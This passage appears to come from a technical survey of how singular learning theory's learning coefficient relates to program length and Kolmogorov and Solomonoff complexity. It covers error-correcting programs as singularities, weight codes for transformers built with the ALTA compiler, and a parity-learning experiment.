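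The direction of a task matters for the same reason. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from their product. A network trained to predict products from factors could have a short prequential code, while a network trained on the same pairs in reverse would have a long code. Ordinary Kolmogorov complexity hardly distinguishes between the two tasks, since a short but slow program can find the factors by trying all candidates. Finzi and colleagues mention a milder example in language models, which learn English better from left to right than in reverse.

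### What the learning coefficient implies about programs

The code lengths with a λ log n term in earlier sections come from Bayesian mixtures over weights. The Solomonoff distribution is a similar mixture over programs. It gives each string the probability that a universal computer fed random bits will produce output beginning with that string. A program of length ℓ contributes 2^(−ℓ), so strings with short programs get high probabilities. The negative logarithm of this probability is also a code length, although it is uncomputable.

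Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect the two mixtures. They construct a program that samples data from a Bayesian model as follows:

1. Start with the whole weight space as a single cell.
2. Before printing the t-th item, divide the current cell and choose one of the pieces at random, with probability proportional to its share of the prior. Repeat this until any two weight vectors in the cell agree on the log-probability of every possible item to within 1/t² nats.
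3. Print an item drawn from the distribution at the centre of the current cell, then go on to the next item.

In their example with two weights, the first item uses the whole square, the second uses one of 4 cells, and the third uses one of 64. The discrepancies add up to at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is π²/6 nats or about 2.4 bits. The log-probability that the program assigns to any dataset is therefore within 2.4 bits of the Bayesian mixture's, however many items there are. The program can be written without knowing the data or its size, so its own length adds only a constant.

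Since this is one of the programs in the Solomonoff distribution, it follows that

Solomonoff code length ≤ n × loss + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant

where the loss is that of the best weights on the data. The proof assumes that the model is computable, that its probabilities change smoothly enough with the weights, and that no outcome ever has a probability below some fixed positive value. The examples must also be independent draws that satisfy the conditions of Watanabe's theorem.

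The bound guarantees a short Solomonoff code for the data when λ is low, but a short code can also exist when λ is high. If the labels follow a fixed rule and the receiver already has the inputs, a program for the rule has the same length for any number of examples. With λ = 1,000 and a million examples, the λ log₂ n term alone is about 20,000 bits, while the Python program for modular addition is 160 bits.

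The constant also matters because it includes a description of the model, and therefore of the architecture. In Lau and colleagues' one-weight model, a random lookup table has a lower λ than the identity function. This does not contradict the bound, because the lookup table is part of the architecture and its full length is included in the constant. So λ can be informative about program length only if the architecture itself has a short description.

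Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives an upper bound on the prediction error of Bayesian learning with neural networks. The bound assumes a uniform prior over real-valued weights but does not require independent examples, so it also applies when the data change after training. Bushnaq relates it to the low-loss volumes that define λ. A mixture code illustrates the idea. If a share V of all weight vectors assigns every label nearly the same probability as the true program does, the mixture needs at most about log₂(1/V) more bits to encode the labels than the true program would, regardless of the order or source of the inputs.

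This becomes a statement about program length only if short programs occupy large volumes. Suppose the network can run a program once 20 of its weights lie within the right eighth of their range. Specifying each of these weights takes 3 bits, so V = 2^(−60) if all the other weights can take any value. But in an ordinary network, random values of the other weights would disturb the output. Unless the architecture can switch them off using few bits, keeping them from disturbing the output may take far more bits than the program.

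### Programs that tolerate errors

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) studies λ when the weights encode programs directly. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time. Its program is a table that specifies what to write, which state to enter next and which way to move for each symbol and internal state. Murfet and Troiani replace every entry in this table with a probability distribution. A universal machine then runs the program for a fixed number of steps, drawing a new sample each time it reads an entry. An ordinary program is the special case in which each distribution gives one value probability 1.

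Near a correct program, the excess loss behaves like the average square of the probability of a wrong answer. If a single misreading with probability w can cause a wrong answer, the excess loss is proportional to w², and this possible error adds 1/2 to λ. If it takes two misreadings of the same entry, the excess loss is proportional to w⁴, and the error adds only 1/4. Murfet and Troiani prove a general version. If the program corrects any combination of up to C errors from a chosen set of d possible errors, and no others can occur, then

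λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1))

λ reflects how many table entries matter and how easily errors in them affect the answers. It doesn't measure a program's length in the usual sense, because all programs in one such space have tables of the same size. Unused entries add nothing to λ, which gives shorter programs some advantage, but a longer program can still have a lower λ.

Suppose a program has 100 possible errors, each of which can change some answer on its own, so λ = 50. A longer program runs the same computation three times and takes a majority vote. Errors in the original part now produce a wrong answer only if at least two occur, so this part contributes at most 100/4 = 25 to λ. If the repetition and voting introduce 20 unprotected errors, they contribute at most 10. The longer program's λ is therefore no more than 35. With 1,000 examples, and ignoring constants, Bayesian learning would weight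 it more heavily by a factor of at least 1,000^15, or 10^45.

This is the case for distinguishing a low λ from a short program, but it depends on which errors we allow. Murfet and Troiani note that a misreading in the last step can change the answer because there is no time left to correct it. Protecting the correction mechanism itself is another problem. Their theorem therefore covers only the chosen errors, and they don't claim that adding error correction always lowers λ in the full space.

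Murfet and Troiani also work through a program that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. It has 30 possible errors, and they run it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. Twenty-four of the errors never change an answer on their own, though some pairs of them do. If only these 24 can occur, the theorem implies that λ is at most 6, whereas half their number is 12. For one error, they also compare this program with a second one for the same task, found by an earlier computer search. The two programs use different instructions, but both have λ = 1/2 in the direction of that error.

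The results also depend on the universal machine. One could give it a shortcut that recognises part of a program and looks up the result instead of running the instructions. Errors in that part would then have no effect, and λ could change. For Kolmogorov complexity, the invariance theorem limits the effect of such choices to a constant. Murfet and Troiani say that no comparable theory exists for the geometry of their programs, and that it is unclear what an invariance theorem would state in that setting.

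### Can a weight code follow program length?

The pseudorandom table rules out a practical method that always finds the shortest program, but a weight code could still give every short program a short codeword, even if nobody can find the right weights. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* constructs such a code for transformers.

The construction uses ALTA, a compiler that translates symbolic programs into transformer weights, to set the main weights so that the transformer acts as an interpreter for a Turing machine. The program goes into a prefix, a series of adjustable vectors placed before the input, with one vector for each bit of the program. More layers allow more computing steps, and a longer prefix allows longer programs. The sender can then encode the weights for a program of z bits in about z bits, plus a constant for the interpreter.

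A code that accepts only such weights would be useless for ordinary training, because it gives all other weights probability zero. The paper therefore also proves the result for a version of Hinton and van Camp's noisy-weight code. Its prior is a mixture of several bell curves, and groups of weights share the same mixture. If one narrow curve represents 0 and another represents 1, each program bit in the prefix adds one bit to the code. The unused part of the prefix adds nothing, because its weights can follow the prior. All layers share the same weights, so more computing steps don't lengthen the code.

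The paper also derives upper limits for simpler codes that lack some of these features:

| Weight code | Upper limit on length, apart from a constant |
|---|---|
| Rounding, shortest sufficient prefix, shared layers | Program length plus the logarithm of the maximum prefix length |
| The same without rounding | A multiple of the program length, plus the same logarithm |
| Full-length prefix, no rounding | Proportional to the maximum prefix length |
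| Full-length prefix, no rounding, separate layers | Proportional to the maximum prefix length plus the time limit |

Ordinary transformers have separate weights in each layer, so codes that treat all weights alike are closest to the last row. In the paper's construction for storing the program in the feed-forward matrices instead of a prefix, both dimensions of these matrices grow with the program, so a program ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many bits. Low-rank factoring wouldn't help much, because the rank also grows with the program. These are upper bounds, and a cleverer construction might lower them.

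Another approach would use the size of the weights. Musat announces a proof that the minimum weight norm matches the minimum program length. Such a result has to restrict the precision of the weights, because a single small weight with unlimited digits could encode a program of any length.

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* tests its mixture code on parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. The 17-byte (136-bit) program `lambda s:sum(s)%2` solves it for sequences of any length. The experiment compares randomly initialised transformers with one whose starting weights came from a hand-written ALTA program.

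| Starting weights | Training minimises | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy beyond the training lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Code length | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Hand-built | Code length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks answered every training question correctly, but only the hand-built one worked on unfamiliar lengths, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time. It also had by far the shortest code, at 870 bits. That is about six times the length of the Python program, which is unusually close for a weight code. The compressed modular-addition networks of DeMoss and colleagues were about a thousand times as long as the program for their task.

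Training from random weights did not find this solution. The resulting network needed more bits than the hand-built one for both the weights and the labels, so the optimiser had failed to minimise the code length rather than reached a different compromise between the two. The paper found a likely reason in a two-layer network that only had to copy its input. The mixture prior had collapsed into a single peak, while a good hand-made solution used several narrow ones. Once the peaks have merged, weights no longer get shorter codes for taking one of a few shared values.

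On one task, the code for a correct network was far shorter than the two million or so bits needed for memorised or partly learned behaviour, but this doesn't show that every network implementing the parity rule would get a short code. A compiler produces weights with few distinct values, which this prior encodes in few bits. If training had found a correct parity network with irregular weights, its code could still have been very long.
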